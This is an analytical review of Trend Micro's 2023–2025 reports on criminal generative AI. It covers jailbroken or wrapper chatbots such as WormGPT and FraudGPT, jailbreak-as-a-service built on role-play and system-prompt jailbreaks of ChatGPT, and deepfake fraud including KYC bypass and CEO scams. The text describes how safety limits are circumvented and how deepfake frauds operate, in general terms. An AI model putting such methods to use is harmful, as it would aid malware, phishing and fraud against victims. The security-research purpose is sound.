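# Trend Micro's reports on criminal generative AI and deepfake fraud

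## The research team and its first survey of criminal AI, 2020 to 2023

Trend Micro, a security company listed in Tokyo, sells software that protects computers, email, networks and cloud services from attack. Since August 2023, a small group of its researchers has published recurring reports on how criminals use generative AI, which produces text, code, images or sound on request. The reports cover chatbots advertised to criminals, paid access to ordinary commercial chatbots with the safety limits bypassed, and deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, videos or voices that pass for a real person. Criminals use deepfakes for CEO fraud, where someone poses as an executive to make an employee transfer money or data. They also use them to get past the KYC ("Know Your Customer") check, the identity check that banks and cryptocurrency exchanges make before opening an account. The company's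 enterprise business, which includes this research, took the name TrendAI in March 2026 (Trend Micro, 2026), so the later reports carry that name.

David Sancho and Vincenzo Ciancaglini are the main authors. Sancho joined the company in 2002, according to RSA Conference's speaker biography, *David Sancho*. Ciancaglini joined in 2012, while working on a doctorate on peer-to-peer networks, and his speaker profile at MIT Technology Review lists analysing underground forums among his duties. TrendAI's *David Sancho* page dates their first report on generative AI to 15 August 2023. Salvatore Gariuolo joined them as a co-author in 2025. They belong to the Forward-Looking Threat Research team, whose job is to spot criminal methods before they spread. One of its directors, Robert McArdle, specialises in open-source intelligence (research using publicly available material) and coordinates investigations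 with police forces, according to his USENIX biography.

The Trend Micro team was studying criminal AI well before ChatGPT existed. In November 2020 it published *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence* with Europol, the European Union's police agency, and the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI). The researchers searched VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus engines, for malware with traces of three popular machine-learning toolkits. They also searched Trend Micro's own records for malware that connected to cloud AI services. Neither search found any. The offerings on the forums were modest, such as bots that imitated human listeners on Spotify, a program for solving CAPTCHA puzzles at 4,000 rubles a week (about $54), and an advertisement for cloning a voice from five seconds of speech. Much of the rest of the report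 consisted of forecasts, including automated scams at scale, and a long case study on deepfakes. The press release was much more alarming than the search results. In it, UNICRI (2020) quoted a Trend Micro manager who described criminals as early adopters with "many more malicious innovations in the works".

### Terms and evidence

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that developers train on large amounts of text until it can answer requests in words or code. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini run on such models. Their developers also train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for malware or phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). A jailbreak is input that gets a model to answer anyway. A criminal LLM is a chatbot advertised to criminals as free of safety limits. A seller can create one in three ways, and the customer sees a chat window in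 each case. The seller can train a model from nothing, which is very expensive, or fine-tune an existing open model, which means training it further on chosen examples to change how it behaves. The third option is to write a wrapper, a program that passes the customer's requests to someone else's model and presents the answers as its own. A wrapper may include a jailbreak in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user writes anything.

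The researchers rely mostly on what people write in the cybercriminal underground, the forums, Telegram channels and shops where criminals trade tools, services and advice. They read posts, advertisements and price lists, watch sellers' demonstration videos, and occasionally test a product. Feike Hacquebord, who leads the team's threat researchers, said in Techzine's *Trend Micro keeps an eye on today's and tomorrow's threats* that the company never pays criminals and does not hack. It works with outside firms that collect underground data, and it reads chat logs that criminal groups leak during disputes. Because the company does not pay criminals, its researchers have difficulty checking whether a product behind a paywall works.

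Such material is good evidence of what is on offer, when it first appeared, its asking price and what other criminals think of it. Large collections can also show trends. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, used a Cambridge collection of more than 100 million forum and chat posts covering over 15 years. But posts do not show how many people buy or how much victims lose. Herley and Florêncio made the classic argument against estimating sales from advertisements in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*. They were writing about chat channels for stolen card numbers, where "rippers", sellers who take the money and deliver nothing, were widespread.

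Herley and Florêncio borrow a model from the economist George Akerlof. In it, a product's quality *q* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Sellers accept any price above *q*, and buyers would pay up to 1.5*q*. If buyers could see the quality, every item would sell. Because they can't, sellers offer only items of quality below *p* at a price *p*. The average quality on offer is then *p*/2, so buyers will pay at most 0.75*p*, which is less than the asking price. This holds at every price, so nothing sells. Herley and Florêncio concluded that a market can be full of activity while little money changes hands, and that adding up asking prices is almost useless for estimating its size.

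A criminal chatbot fits this description fairly well, because a buyer cannot inspect the model behind it. Forums reduce the problem with reviews and free trial copies for reviewers. But *Malla* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2024) found 14 chatbot services on underground markets, and only three of them came with a trial copy.

In 2023, Trend Micro concluded that not much was happening in criminal AI. That conclusion deserves more weight than a warning would, because a company that sells security products does better when its customers are worried.

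### "Hype vs. Reality", August 2023

Sancho and Ciancaglini opened *Hype vs. Reality* by asking whether generative AI was disrupting the criminal underground as it was disrupting the software industry. They answered in one word, "No." Criminals were interested in AI, and Hack Forums, a large English-language forum, had opened a section called "Dark AI". But the conversations there were mostly about getting round ChatGPT's restrictions or whether a criminal alternative existed. They found no meaningful discussion of open models such as Llama, attacks on AI systems, or image generators. They thought criminals had little reason to build their own model when ChatGPT already worked well enough.

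The uses they did find were ordinary. Malware developers asked ChatGPT for snippets of code and pasted them into larger programs, much as other programmers do. One user of the forum Cracked.io offered a bot for inflating play counts on SoundCloud and said that ChatGPT had written almost all of it. In April 2023 the developer of GoMailPro, a program that criminals use mainly for sending spam, announced that it could now draft messages with ChatGPT. Sancho and Ciancaglini qualified this claim with "allegedly" because their only source was the sales thread. ChatGPT is well suited to spam, though, because spammers need persuasive text in many languages, including some they don't speak.

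Much of the discussion was about jailbreaks. In a common type, the user asks the chatbot to play a character who has no rules. Users shared and modified these prompts on the forum and voted on them at a public website. When OpenAI disabled one, someone would write another.

The authors treated only one of the criminal chatbots as a serious product. A seller announced WormGPT on Hack Forums in March 2023, while it was still in development, and released it in June for €100 a month, €550 a year, or €5,000 for a private installation. The seller insisted that it was a system of its own and no jailbroken ChatGPT. In an interview with Krebs on Security (2023), its creator, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, said that it ran on GPT-J 6B, a small, freely available model, and that roughly 200 customers had paid. He also said that he had begun blocking some subjects, ransomware among them. The interview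 appeared on 8 August. On the same day he stopped sales and blamed the media attention. (Other sellers revived the name in 2024.)

Sancho and Ciancaglini judged WormGPT "most likely the only example of an actual custom LLM" on Hack Forums. This judgment rests largely on the seller's claims, which were inconsistent. He told Krebs on Security that WormGPT was no different from any other uncensored AI, or from ChatGPT with jailbreaks, except for its large data set. The product did work in some form, because the security firm SlashNext used it in July to write a fraudulent payment email. But Lin and colleagues paid for access and received nothing, and they found forum users with the same complaint. They also traced 84 payments, worth $28,325, to two cryptocurrency addresses that WormGPT used, which is rare evidence of actual sales. The payments ran from 20 July to 12 September, five weeks after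 the announced closure.

### Four chatbots from one Telegram channel

On 22 July 2023, a Telegram channel called Cashflow Cartel began advertising an unnamed AI service for $90 a month. The advertisement promised malicious code and phishing websites, and claimed more than 3,000 successful users. Five days later, the channel was offering several named products, including FraudGPT, DarkBARD and DarkBERT. The channel's administrator claimed to be only a reseller and never explained clearly what each product did. All the offers had disappeared before the end of August.

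The security company Netenrich had published the first account of FraudGPT in July. It drew on the seller's promotional material, described what the tool would let criminals do, and gave a price of $200 a month or $1,700 a year. Sancho and Ciancaglini recorded less than half that monthly price on Telegram, and Lin and colleagues collected a third set of figures:

| Product | Sancho and Ciancaglini | Lin and colleagues |
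|---|---|---|
| FraudGPT | $90 a month | €90 a month |
| DarkBARD | $100 a month | $80 a month |
| DarkBERT | $110 a month | $90 a month |
| DarkGPT | $200 for life | $0.78 per 50 messages |

The two DarkGPT prices are so far apart that they may well belong to different products with the same name. Sellers in this market readily reused names. Someone on Hack Forums had already claimed in March to be building a DarkGPT, and DarkBERT is also the name of a legitimate research model for classifying dark-web pages, which its makers did not appear to offer to outsiders.

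Sancho and Ciancaglini thought it very unlikely that these four products were new criminal models. Judging by WormGPT, even a dedicated team needs months to produce one customised model, yet somebody was apparently offering four at once, each with its own computing costs. Nobody could show that any of them worked, either. Even for FraudGPT, the best known, the researchers found only promotional text and the seller's demonstration videos. They supposed that the products were wrappers that added a jailbreak to users' requests and sent them to ChatGPT or Google's Bard (now Gemini) through stolen accounts. They thought DarkGPT's single payment supported this explanation, because it suited a simple script better than a service with monthly running costs.

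The argument from cost is the weaker of the two. It counts against the idea that someone trained four models at length, but a seller can also adapt an open model lightly and cheaply. Hughes and colleagues describe one such method, low-rank adaptation, which runs on consumer hardware. The argument from missing proof is harder to explain away, and later evidence supported it. Lin and colleagues paid for FraudGPT and never received access. The DarkBERT seller broke off the deal when they asked what the product could do. This suggests that at least some of these products were scams that lacked even a wrapper around an existing model.

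A seller advertised Evil-GPT on BreachForums on 9 August 2023 as an alternative to WormGPT, for $10. A forum user who claimed to have tested it reported that it needed an OpenAI key, the code that gives a developer's program access to OpenAI's models. The seller's own model would not need a key, so Sancho and Ciancaglini concluded that Evil-GPT was a wrapper around OpenAI's models. They suspected the same of WolfGPT, because they had found what might be its code online.

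Lin and colleagues later obtained the source code of both products and found calls to OpenAI's Davinci models, which confirmed an earlier guess based on forum posts. Both products stopped working when OpenAI retired those models in January 2024.

One BreachForums user pointed out at the time that a wrapper could still be worth buying, since the $10 might be a bargain if it covered someone else's OpenAI key, a working jailbreak and a hidden connection. Some wrappers did work. Lin and colleagues found that EscapeGPT, whose web traffic included the names of an OpenAI model and a jailbreak, produced malicious code that compiled and that antivirus engines missed.

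### Two forecasts and a contradiction

Sancho and Ciancaglini based their first forecast on this. They wrote that the future looked like a service that wraps ChatGPT in an interface with the jailbreak already in place, perhaps with an anonymous account and a VPN to hide the user's connection. The team later named this jailbreak-as-a-service. The two researchers also imagined one criminal group maintaining a menu of tested prompts for everyone else, though they were less sure about that.

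Their second forecast was that fake audio would spread among criminals well before fake video. A passable deepfake video had become quick to make, but one that could fool an attentive victim still took many hours of professional editing. In April 2023, the security firm Intel 471 looked at video products offered on underground forums for about $500 and up, and found none fully convincing. Criminals had no repeatable scheme that would earn back the cost of something better. Faking a voice was much easier. It requires enough recordings of the victim, which are seldom hard to find for a chief executive.

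The report is less convincing on what AI did for beginners. After answering "No" to the question of disruption, the researchers wrote that AI had "tremendously lowered" the bar to becoming a cybercriminal, and that people without coding knowledge could now start making malware. None of their examples shows a beginner doing this successfully. They did warn that they expected the whole assessment to be out of date within three months.

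Another security company, Sophos, examined much of the same ground later that year in *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*. Its researchers read discussions on four forums: Exploit and XSS, which are Russian-language and more professional, and Breach Forums and Hack Forums. AI was a minor subject. Two of the forums had fewer than 100 posts about it, compared with almost 1,000 about cryptocurrencies over a similar period. Sophos cited Trend Micro's report and confirmed its findings that jailbreaks made up a large share of the discussion, that WormGPT and FraudGPT had many imitators, and that criminal AI was still in its infancy. The two companies read some of the same forums and even the same advertisements, so their findings are only partly independent. Sophos also cautioned that four forums do not represent all criminals and that busier discussions might be taking place in less visible places.

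Sophos's main addition was its account of what criminals thought of the AI tools, and many were unimpressed. Users accused the sellers of WormGPT and FraudGPT of fraud. One person who tried the demonstration of XXXGPT, which was advertised at $90 a month as having no restrictions, found that it still refused requests. Others worried that OpenAI or the police could read what they typed, or that antivirus software would recognise AI-written code. Sophos found only a few examples of malware or attack tools made with AI, and all were still demonstrations.

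Beginners fared worst. They were eager to have a chatbot write malware for them, but they often could not get past its refusals or, when they did, could not understand the errors in the code. In 2026, Hughes and colleagues similarly concluded that people with little skill got less from AI coding tools than from ready-made scripts already in circulation.

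## Jailbreak services and the first deepfake sellers, 2024

By May 2024 the researchers thought their forecast of a ready-jailbroken ChatGPT, sold as a service, had come true. Ciancaglini and Sancho updated their survey of the criminal underground in *Beyond the Hype*, a talk at the RSA Conference in San Francisco, and TrendAI published a written version, *Back to the Hype*, on 8 May. In 2023 they had expected their first assessment to be out of date within three months, but eight months later they wrote that their conclusions had not changed. Criminals still lagged behind industry in adopting AI, and the researchers remained sceptical about advanced AI-powered malware. The main difference was that criminals seemed to have given up training their own models and were selling access to other people's.

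### Jailbreak-as-a-service

According to TrendAI, a jailbreak service offers three things:

- an anonymised connection to a legitimate model, usually ChatGPT
- full privacy
- a jailbreak that the seller guarantees will work and keeps up to date

A criminal who uses ChatGPT directly risks leaving a trail. Microsoft and OpenAI had already shown that they could profile state-backed hackers from their questions and internet addresses. In SecurityWeek's *Criminal Use of AI Growing, But Lags Behind Defenders* (2024), the researchers said that the new services probably hid their customers behind stolen accounts. Subscribers also pay the seller to do the tedious work of finding new jailbreaks. Ciancaglini explained in MIT Technology Review's *Five ways criminals are using AI* that someone has to invent and test each one, which then works for a couple of weeks until OpenAI updates its model.

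The sellers of EscapeGPT and LoopGPT openly offered a working jailbreak for OpenAI's models and promised privacy. LoopGPT's seller had built it on FlowGPT, a legitimate website where anyone can pick a model, write a system prompt and publish the result as a chatbot. BlackhatGPT's seller presented it as a completely new criminal model and made videos of it writing malicious code. One video showed a web address, where the researchers found a plain interface that sent a jailbreaking prompt to OpenAI.

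This evidence comes from the service itself, so it is better than what the team had for most products in 2023, but it doesn't show that customers got what they paid for. Lin and colleagues paid for BlackhatGPT, the most expensive of their 14 services at $199 a month, and never received access. EscapeGPT, at $64.98 a month, worked but was offline by March 2024, two months before the team named it as an example.

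Jailbreak services also weren't as new as the researchers suggested. Lin and colleagues found an advertisement for one, CodeGPT, on Hack Forums on 12 April 2023. They also found 198 free chatbots on FlowGPT and a similar site, Poe, that produced malicious code, phishing emails or scam websites on request. The ones on FlowGPT averaged about 10,600 uses each, compared with about 3,800 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary chatbots. The users weren't necessarily criminals, because Lin and colleagues classified chatbots by what they would produce, not by what people asked for. But free jailbreaks were plentiful and their output could be very similar to that of the paid services, so customers were mostly paying for upkeep and anonymity.

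The researchers put products advertised without a demonstration into a separate group of possible scams. SecurityWeek listed FraudGPT, XXXGPT, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT, DarkBARD, DarkBERT and DarkGPT in this group. The group was too broad, because Lin and colleagues had obtained working copies of XXXGPT, WolfGPT and Evil-GPT, and of something called DarkGPT. Sancho was less dismissive in Silicon's *Cybercriminal Trends and Hypes*, where he repeated the team's 2023 suspicion that four of the products were wrappers. Someone who sees only the sales thread can't easily tell a poor wrapper from a fraud.

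TrendAI again found criminals using the models to help write malware and deceive people. Predator, a hacking toolkit, had gained a ChatGPT function for writing messages, as GoMailPro had the year before. The researchers now thought translation mattered most, because it let criminal groups expand into new countries.

Lin and colleagues showed people a mix of genuine emails, ordinary phishing emails and phishing emails written by criminal chatbots. Participants recognised 78 per cent of the chatbots' phishing emails but only 69 per cent of the ordinary ones. The chatbots mostly wrote urgent demands for account details, which made readers suspicious, while human writers more often sent an invoice or a job offer and waited for a reply. The test used chatbots from 2023, left out sender addresses and didn't cover translation. Still, it doesn't support the idea that a criminal chatbot automatically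 made phishing more convincing.

### Three rules and a missing successor

The researchers proposed three rules to explain the slow pace. Criminals want an easy life, so they look for the least effort and the least risk of prison for a given return. They adopt a new tool only if it brings a better return than their existing tools. And they prefer evolution to revolution, changing a working scheme one part at a time, because anything unfamiliar adds risk.

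The researchers used these rules to explain why nobody had made a serious successor to WormGPT. Training a new foundation model, the large general-purpose kind that underlies ChatGPT, costs a great deal in computing and staff, and jailbreaking an existing model still worked. Both points are true, but they don't fully explain the lack of a successor, because WormGPT itself ran on a free model, as its creator had told Krebs on Security. A successor would have needed only another free model and perhaps some fine-tuning. The researchers noted that Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, already had more than 6,700 language models.

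The second rule explains more. Lin and colleagues found that two freely available uncensored models did worse at malicious code and phishing than OpenAI's older Davinci models. A seller who fine-tuned a small free model in 2024 would probably have had a worse product. He would also have remembered how much attention WormGPT's creator attracted.

The first rule is harder to apply because customers take less risk by running a model on their own computers, which leaves no record with OpenAI and needs no stolen account. Criminals who cared mainly about not getting caught should have preferred this, even if the model was somewhat worse. At least one seller did offer a freely available model as a service. Lin and colleagues traced FreedomGPT, which cost $10 per 100 messages, to an uncensored version of Meta's Llama 2. The payments they traced to WormGPT also look like a fair return for a small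 group.

The same rules could also have explained a second WormGPT, had one appeared. They describe cautious businesspeople sensibly, but they include no threshold for how much better a tool must be before criminals switch to it, so they are much more useful for explaining a delay than for predicting when it will end.

The researchers wrote that disruptive attacks were already possible but would "probably not see widespread adoption for another 12 to 24 months", which means between May 2025 and May 2026 at the earliest. They didn't define "disruptive" or "widespread", so it is hard to say what would prove the prediction wrong.

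### Deepfakes for sale

Intel 471 had already found deepfake video products on underground forums in 2023. In 2024, Trend Micro's researchers were struck that sellers now behaved like commercial artists, posting price lists and portfolios of their best work on Telegram, usually deepfakes of celebrities. Prices ranged from US$10 for an image to US$500 for a minute of video, and were sometimes higher.

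Some sellers specialised in getting past know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges often ask new customers for a photograph of themselves holding an identity document, and these sellers used stolen documents to fake such photographs. Some guaranteed success with particular exchanges. Ciancaglini told MIT Technology Review that he had found services for getting past the check at Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, for as little as $70, and described the techniques as "still fairly basic".

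The researchers wrote in their summary that some of these services were bypassing identity checks. As evidence, they published a sample image, a price list and the sellers' guarantees. They did not report trying an image on an exchange or finding an account opened with one. The services certainly existed, but their success rate was unknown.

Video deepfakes worked best on people who had never met the person being imitated, such as the targets of a fake Elon Musk promoting an investment scheme. Someone who knew the person well would notice that something was wrong, so for those victims criminals preferred to fake the voice. This was cheaper and more convincing, and usually needed only a few seconds of speech from social media. In a virtual kidnapping, for instance, the victim hears what sounds like a relative in distress and then a demand for ransom. Ciancaglini advised families to agree on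 a secret word and change it regularly, and said he had set one up with his grandmother.

All this fitted the team's 2023 forecast that fake audio would spread before fake video. But video could already do serious damage in a targeted attack. Criminals in Hong Kong had reportedly just used a deepfake of a company's chief financial officer to take $25 million from the company.

### "Surging Hype", July 2024

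Twelve weeks later, on 30 July, Sancho and Ciancaglini published *Surging Hype*, which had quite a different tone. It opened by saying that criminal abuse of generative AI was "developing at a blazing pace".

In 2024, Trend Micro's researchers found underground shops selling WormGPT again, in "original", "advanced" and "ultimate" versions, without explaining the differences. The researchers couldn't tell whether these continued the old project or only used its famous name. DarkBERT was also back on sale. Sellers offered both with a "Siri kit", which the researchers assumed meant voice control. They suggested that, if confirmed, this would be the first time these criminals had introduced an innovation before legitimate companies did. But in the same paragraph they compared it to the Humane pin and the Rabbit R1, two devices that legitimate companies had designed for talking to AI.

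Among the new names, DarkGemini could process pictures, and TorGPT's seller claimed that it could generate them, though the researchers noted that criminals could use an ordinary image generator for that. Otherwise the two resembled earlier products. The researchers concluded that demand for criminal LLMs was growing "slowly but steadily" but that they had yet to see a real one. Most of the products were jailbreak services or scams. If anything, this was a lower estimate of how many real criminal LLMs existed than in May, when they had still treated WormGPT as the one real example.

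The alarm came mainly from a new set of deepfake applications:

| Product | What the seller advertised | Use the researchers feared |
|---|---|---|
| DeepNude Pro | Fake nudes made from a clothed photograph | Sexual blackmail |
| Deepfake 3D Pro | A talking 3D figure made from a photograph | KYC checks, celebrity investment scams |
| Deepfake AI | A different face in a recorded video | Compromising videos, fake news |
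| SwapFace | A different face on live video | Fraudulent video calls |
| Avatar AI VideoCallSpoofer | A 3D figure that copies an actor's movements live | Fraudulent video calls |

In May the researchers described people who made deepfakes to order. By July sellers were also offering software that let criminals make their own, and two of these tools worked during live calls. The range of possible victims also widened, because making fake nudes of private individuals, including minors, requires only an ordinary photograph.

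It is much less clear how well these tools worked, because the researchers took their descriptions largely from advertisements and did not test the tools. They hedged with "supposedly" and "if their advertisements are to be believed", and showed stills from a demonstration video for only one of the five, SwapFace. They also conceded that such technology was "not exactly novel". But in their conclusion they wrote, without hedging, that deepfake tools had become considerably more sophisticated within weeks. They gave no figures for buyers or victims.

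The two updates are compatible, because the number of products on sale can grow quickly while criminals adopt them slowly. Trend Micro made a similar point in its short summary of the July report, saying that more deepfake tools were on offer but that criminals had adopted malicious AI "relatively slowly". Ciancaglini and Sancho later dropped this distinction in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* (2026), where they described the July update as evidence of "a surge in both capability and adoption", although it was evidence only of a surge in advertising.

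### Press coverage and a product launch

Journalists mostly followed the tone of the update they were covering. After the May report, the payments news site PYMNTS wrote that criminals had been slow to embrace AI. Schneier (2024), in *How Criminals Are Using Generative AI*, relayed the main findings on his security blog without comment. SecurityWeek quoted the researchers saying that criminal adoption was "way, way behind industry adoption", though its headline compared criminals with defenders. MIT Technology Review, by contrast, drew on an interview with Ciancaglini and reported a big boost in criminal productivity, which the May report had not measured.

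Coverage in July was more alarmed and less accurate. *Cybercriminal abuse of generative AI on the rise*, Barcelona's article for an insurance magazine, repeated the phrase "blazing pace" and left out the researchers' conclusion that they had yet to see an actual criminal LLM. It also quoted a statement that the criminal chatbots were "specifically trained on malicious data". The researchers were partly to blame, because they had reprinted that sentence from their May report, where it already contradicted their findings. The Brazilian site IT Section went further and applied the statement to the face-swapping applications, which it described as trained on malicious source code.

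The company's publicity made even stronger claims. In August its Hong Kong office issued a press release, Trend Micro's *Alarming Surge in AI-Driven Cybercrime in H1 2024* (2024), which listed the jailbreak services and deepfake offers but gave no count of AI-driven attacks. The only large number in it was 75.9 billion blocked threats of all kinds. An AI-generated entry in an incident database, OECD's *Surge in AI-Powered Cybercrime Hits New High in H1 2024* (2024), then placed that number next to a warning about rising AI-enabled attacks, so a reader could easily have taken it as a measure of those attacks.

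Trend Micro had a commercial interest in deepfake detection by then. On 30 July, the day *Surging Hype* appeared, Trend Micro (2024) launched Deepfake Inspector, a free program that warns users if someone on a video call may be using a deepfake. The company promised similar detection for business customers soon. The announcement linked to both updates and cited a "dramatic increase" in criminal AI tools, a phrase that The Manila Times (2024) repeated in September. Sancho and Ciancaglini also recommended the program at the end of their report.

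This is a good reason to distrust the emphasis of the July report. Its most alarming passages went further than the evidence, and they concerned fake faces on live calls, which Deepfake Inspector detects. But it is not a reason to think that the researchers invented the advertisements. They also kept a conclusion that was less useful for marketing, that most criminal chatbots were jailbreak services or scams. And Trend Micro's product launches did not always come with alarming reports. Shortly before the RSA Conference in May, the company had launched AI Gateway, a tool for controlling how employees use chatbots (Trend Micro, 2024), but the update that the researchers presented at the conference was calm.

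## Deepfake fraud and a hands-on test of a criminal chatbot, 2025

By July 2025, some of the deepfake tools that criminals had been selling to each other in 2024 had gone out of use. In TrendAI's *Deepfake It 'til You Make It*, published on 9 July, Sancho, Ciancaglini and their new co-author, Salvatore Gariuolo, attributed this to ordinary commercial and free software becoming cheap and good enough to replace the criminal products. Chatbot sellers had similarly given up on their own models already and were offering access to ChatGPT instead. Later in 2025, the three researchers tested Xanthorox, a chatbot whose seller claimed it ran on its own model, and found signs that it used Google's Gemini.

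### Broad and targeted fraud

The researchers sorted deepfake crimes by victim and by whether they were broad or targeted. A broad fraud requires little or no knowledge of the victim, so a criminal can reuse the same fake. A targeted fraud requires research into a particular company or family.

| Victim | Broad | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | KYC bypass | CEO fraud, fake job candidates |
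| Individuals | Fake celebrity advertisements, romance scams, sexual blackmail, abuse images of children | Virtual kidnapping, "stranded traveller" scams |

Criminals can also aim romance scams and sexual blackmail at specific people. The researchers saw criminals putting most of their effort into attacks on companies, though they gave no counts.

Trend Micro's team noted in 2024 that strangers are easier to fool than people who know the person being imitated, so a deepfake aimed at a broad audience can be less convincing. In CEO fraud and virtual kidnapping, the victim may know that person well, so the criminal has to rely on pressure as well as the likeness.

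### CEO fraud and the Hong Kong case

The researchers' main example of CEO fraud was the US$25 million theft in Hong Kong. Fortune (2024) and other outlets identified the victim in May 2024 as Arup, a British engineering and design firm.

In mid-January 2024, an employee in the finance department of Arup's Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction, seemingly from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee was suspicious at first, but then joined a video conference with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of whom were fakes. The fake chief financial officer spent most of the call giving payment instructions and ended it in a hurry, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. More instructions followed by instant message. Over a week, the employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million to five local bank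 accounts, the South China Morning Post reported.

The Trend Micro researchers described the call as a "real-time video conversation", but a senior police officer told reporters that the criminals had made the deepfakes in advance, using video and audio of the executives from YouTube, and that the fakes never talked with the victim (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). The Hong Kong government repeated the police account in *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024.

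The criminals in the Arup theft needed only some prepared footage, a reason to hang up early and an employee who would not interrupt the boss. The theft therefore doesn't show the danger of software that swaps faces during live calls, which had alarmed the team most in July 2024, although people often cite it as proof. The Hong Kong Government described a second case, from May 2024, that seems to have worked in much the same way. Someone posing as a chief financial officer contacted an employee of a trading company on WhatsApp, and the two then spent almost 30 minutes in a video conference. The employee sent nearly HK$4 million. Police believe the criminal was playing altered versions of public videos.

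Hong Kong police's suggestions for checking a caller's identity include asking them to turn their head, asking a question that only the real person could answer, and phoning the person. A recording fails the first two tests, but a live face swap might pass the head-turning test, so phoning the person is the safest of the suggestions.

### Job candidates, bank customers and relatives

A criminal can use AI to pose as a strong candidate for a remote job. They write an excellent CV by copying a real person's career, usually from LinkedIn. In the video interview, they use live deepfake software to match the face on the profile and a chatbot to answer technical questions well. The company hires the candidate and sends out a laptop. The new employee draws a salary for a few months without attracting attention, then steals internal data or installs ransomware. The researchers said this fraud had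 emerged over the previous two years, but they gave no example of a company that had suffered it.

In KYC bypass, a criminal deceives a bank or cryptocurrency exchange that checks new customers by comparing a live picture of their face with an identity document. The criminal supplies a document in someone else's name and a matching deepfake. If the deepfake passes the check, the company sees only an ordinary new account. The fraud may come to light much later, when investigators trace stolen money to a person who never opened the account. The criminal doesn't need to study a particular bank and can try the same deepfake at another.

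Hong Kong police had evidence of a similar method before the 2025 report. According to the Hong Kong Government, officers arrested nine people in August 2023 on suspicion of using stolen identities and a face-swapping program to apply for online loans. The applications ran from September 2022 to July 2023 and involved HK$200,000 (roughly US$25,000). It was the first such case the city's police had solved.

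In a virtual kidnapping, the victim hears the cloned voice of a relative who is safe and knows nothing about it. The victim can expose the fraud by reaching that relative, so the criminal tries to get the ransom first. Criminals also use cloned voices in the "stranded traveller" scam. They take over someone's email account and write to everyone in the address book, saying that the owner has had an accident or is stuck abroad and needs money at once. A voice message in the owner's cloned voice makes this old story more believable.

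In a romance scam, the criminal spends weeks or months winning the victim's trust, often posing as an attractive stranger or a cryptocurrency expert, and uses deepfake videos or live calls to back up the story. Criminals who use fake nudes for sexual blackmail don't have to persuade victims to send compromising pictures.

### Ordinary software replaces criminal tools

Most of these frauds require a cloned voice, a swapped face or an invented person on video, and TrendAI listed 25 products that could make them or produce fake nudes. Prices were low:

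| Type of tool | Example | Price in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Voice cloning | ElevenLabs | Free plan, then $5 to $1,320 a month |
| Talking avatar | HeyGen | Free plan, then from $29 a month |
| Face swap in a recorded video | Deepfakes Web | $10 a video |
| Face swap on a live call | Avatarify | Free |
| Fake nudes from a photograph | Several websites | Free, or up to about $22 a month |

In 2024, by comparison, criminals charged up to $500, and sometimes more, for a minute of custom video. Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, told the World Economic Forum (2025) that someone "with very little technical skill" could copy a voice, an image or even a video.

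The evidence that criminals had switched comes from three forum posts. In November 2024, someone shared a tutorial on making deepfake videos with a free program, detailed enough for any reader to follow. In December, a seller offered a package of manuals, software and personal help for passing identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges, dating apps and online casinos. In January 2025, another seller offered to make images for KYC checks and listed two free face-swapping programs and a voice changer as the tools.

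These posts support the finding better for free, open-source software, which they show criminals using, than for commercial services. Only one of the 25 products in the price lists, a free face-swapping program, appears in any of the three posts. The lists show what criminals could buy, but they aren't evidence that criminals were buying it. Custom tools also hadn't disappeared, since the December package included a private deepfake program. The researchers wrote, with suitable caution, that the decline of the criminal tools "could be attributed to" the spread of general-purpose ones. They didn't say which tools had gone, or how many.

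Criminals have a good reason to prefer free programs, which run on their own computers. Commercial services have customer accounts and payment records, and they may keep logs. Free programs do require some skill and often a powerful graphics card. The researchers wanted providers to verify users' identities, filter requests, keep records and mark their output as AI-made, and they complained that services often remove the watermark for paying customers. Such measures would make commercial services riskier for criminals but would hardly affect someone who runs open-source software at home.

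### How common the frauds were

The researchers wrote that KYC bypass "seems to be the biggest application" of deepfakes, probably because criminals can launder money through an anonymous exchange account. It is prominent on the forums, but its share of actual deepfake use is probably smaller than its share of posts. Criminals sell KYC bypass to each other and so advertise it, while a romance-scam gang that makes its own videos has no need to post about them. As in 2024, the evidence that the method worked was a seller's word; in January 2025, a seller claimed to have got past the checks at two exchanges.

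The arrests in the report were for scams against individuals, whereas the forum posts were mostly about deceiving companies. In October 2024, Hong Kong police arrested 27 people over deepfake romance scams. In 2025, Spanish police arrested six people over an investment scam that used fake advertisements with national celebrities. Neither the arrests nor the posts are a representative sample of deepfake crime, so the ranking is best read as a ranking of what criminals discuss.

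The report's only measurement of growth is for conversational scams, such as romance scams, in which the criminal wins the victim over through long exchanges. Citing "internal data", the researchers wrote that deepfakes were used in 4 per cent of "attempted scam video scenarios" in February 2025 and 24 per cent in March.

How much the sixfold rise in a month means depends on how many videos the company examined, which the researchers didn't say. If it was 25 in each month, the rise was from one deepfake to six, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in ten. If it was 2,500, the rise was from 100 to 600, and chance would not explain it. Even then, two months are too few to establish a trend. The researchers also didn't define a "scam video scenario" or explain how they identified the deepfakes, so a change in the detection software could have changed the figure.

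The figure's meaning also depends on where the videos came from. Trend Micro offers consumers a deepfake scan that they switch on themselves during a video call. People are more likely to do that when something already seems wrong, so the scan's data would describe suspicious calls rather than calls in general. The researchers did not say whether their figure came from this scan. The figure is reasonable evidence that the company was detecting some deepfakes in attempted scams by early 2025, but it doesn't show how fast they were spreading.

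Trend Micro again claimed more in its publicity than in its research. The press release, *AI-Generated Media Drives Real-World Fraud, Identity Theft, and Business Compromise* (2025), announced that financial firms were seeing "a surge in deepfake attempts" to get past KYC checks, but the report has no figures on such attempts. An OECD incident database entry, *Deepfake AI Tools Fuel Surge in Cybercrime and Fraud* (2025), then classified a news site's copy of the release as an "AI Incident", a label for harm that has already happened, although the release described types of fraud and mentioned no particular victim.

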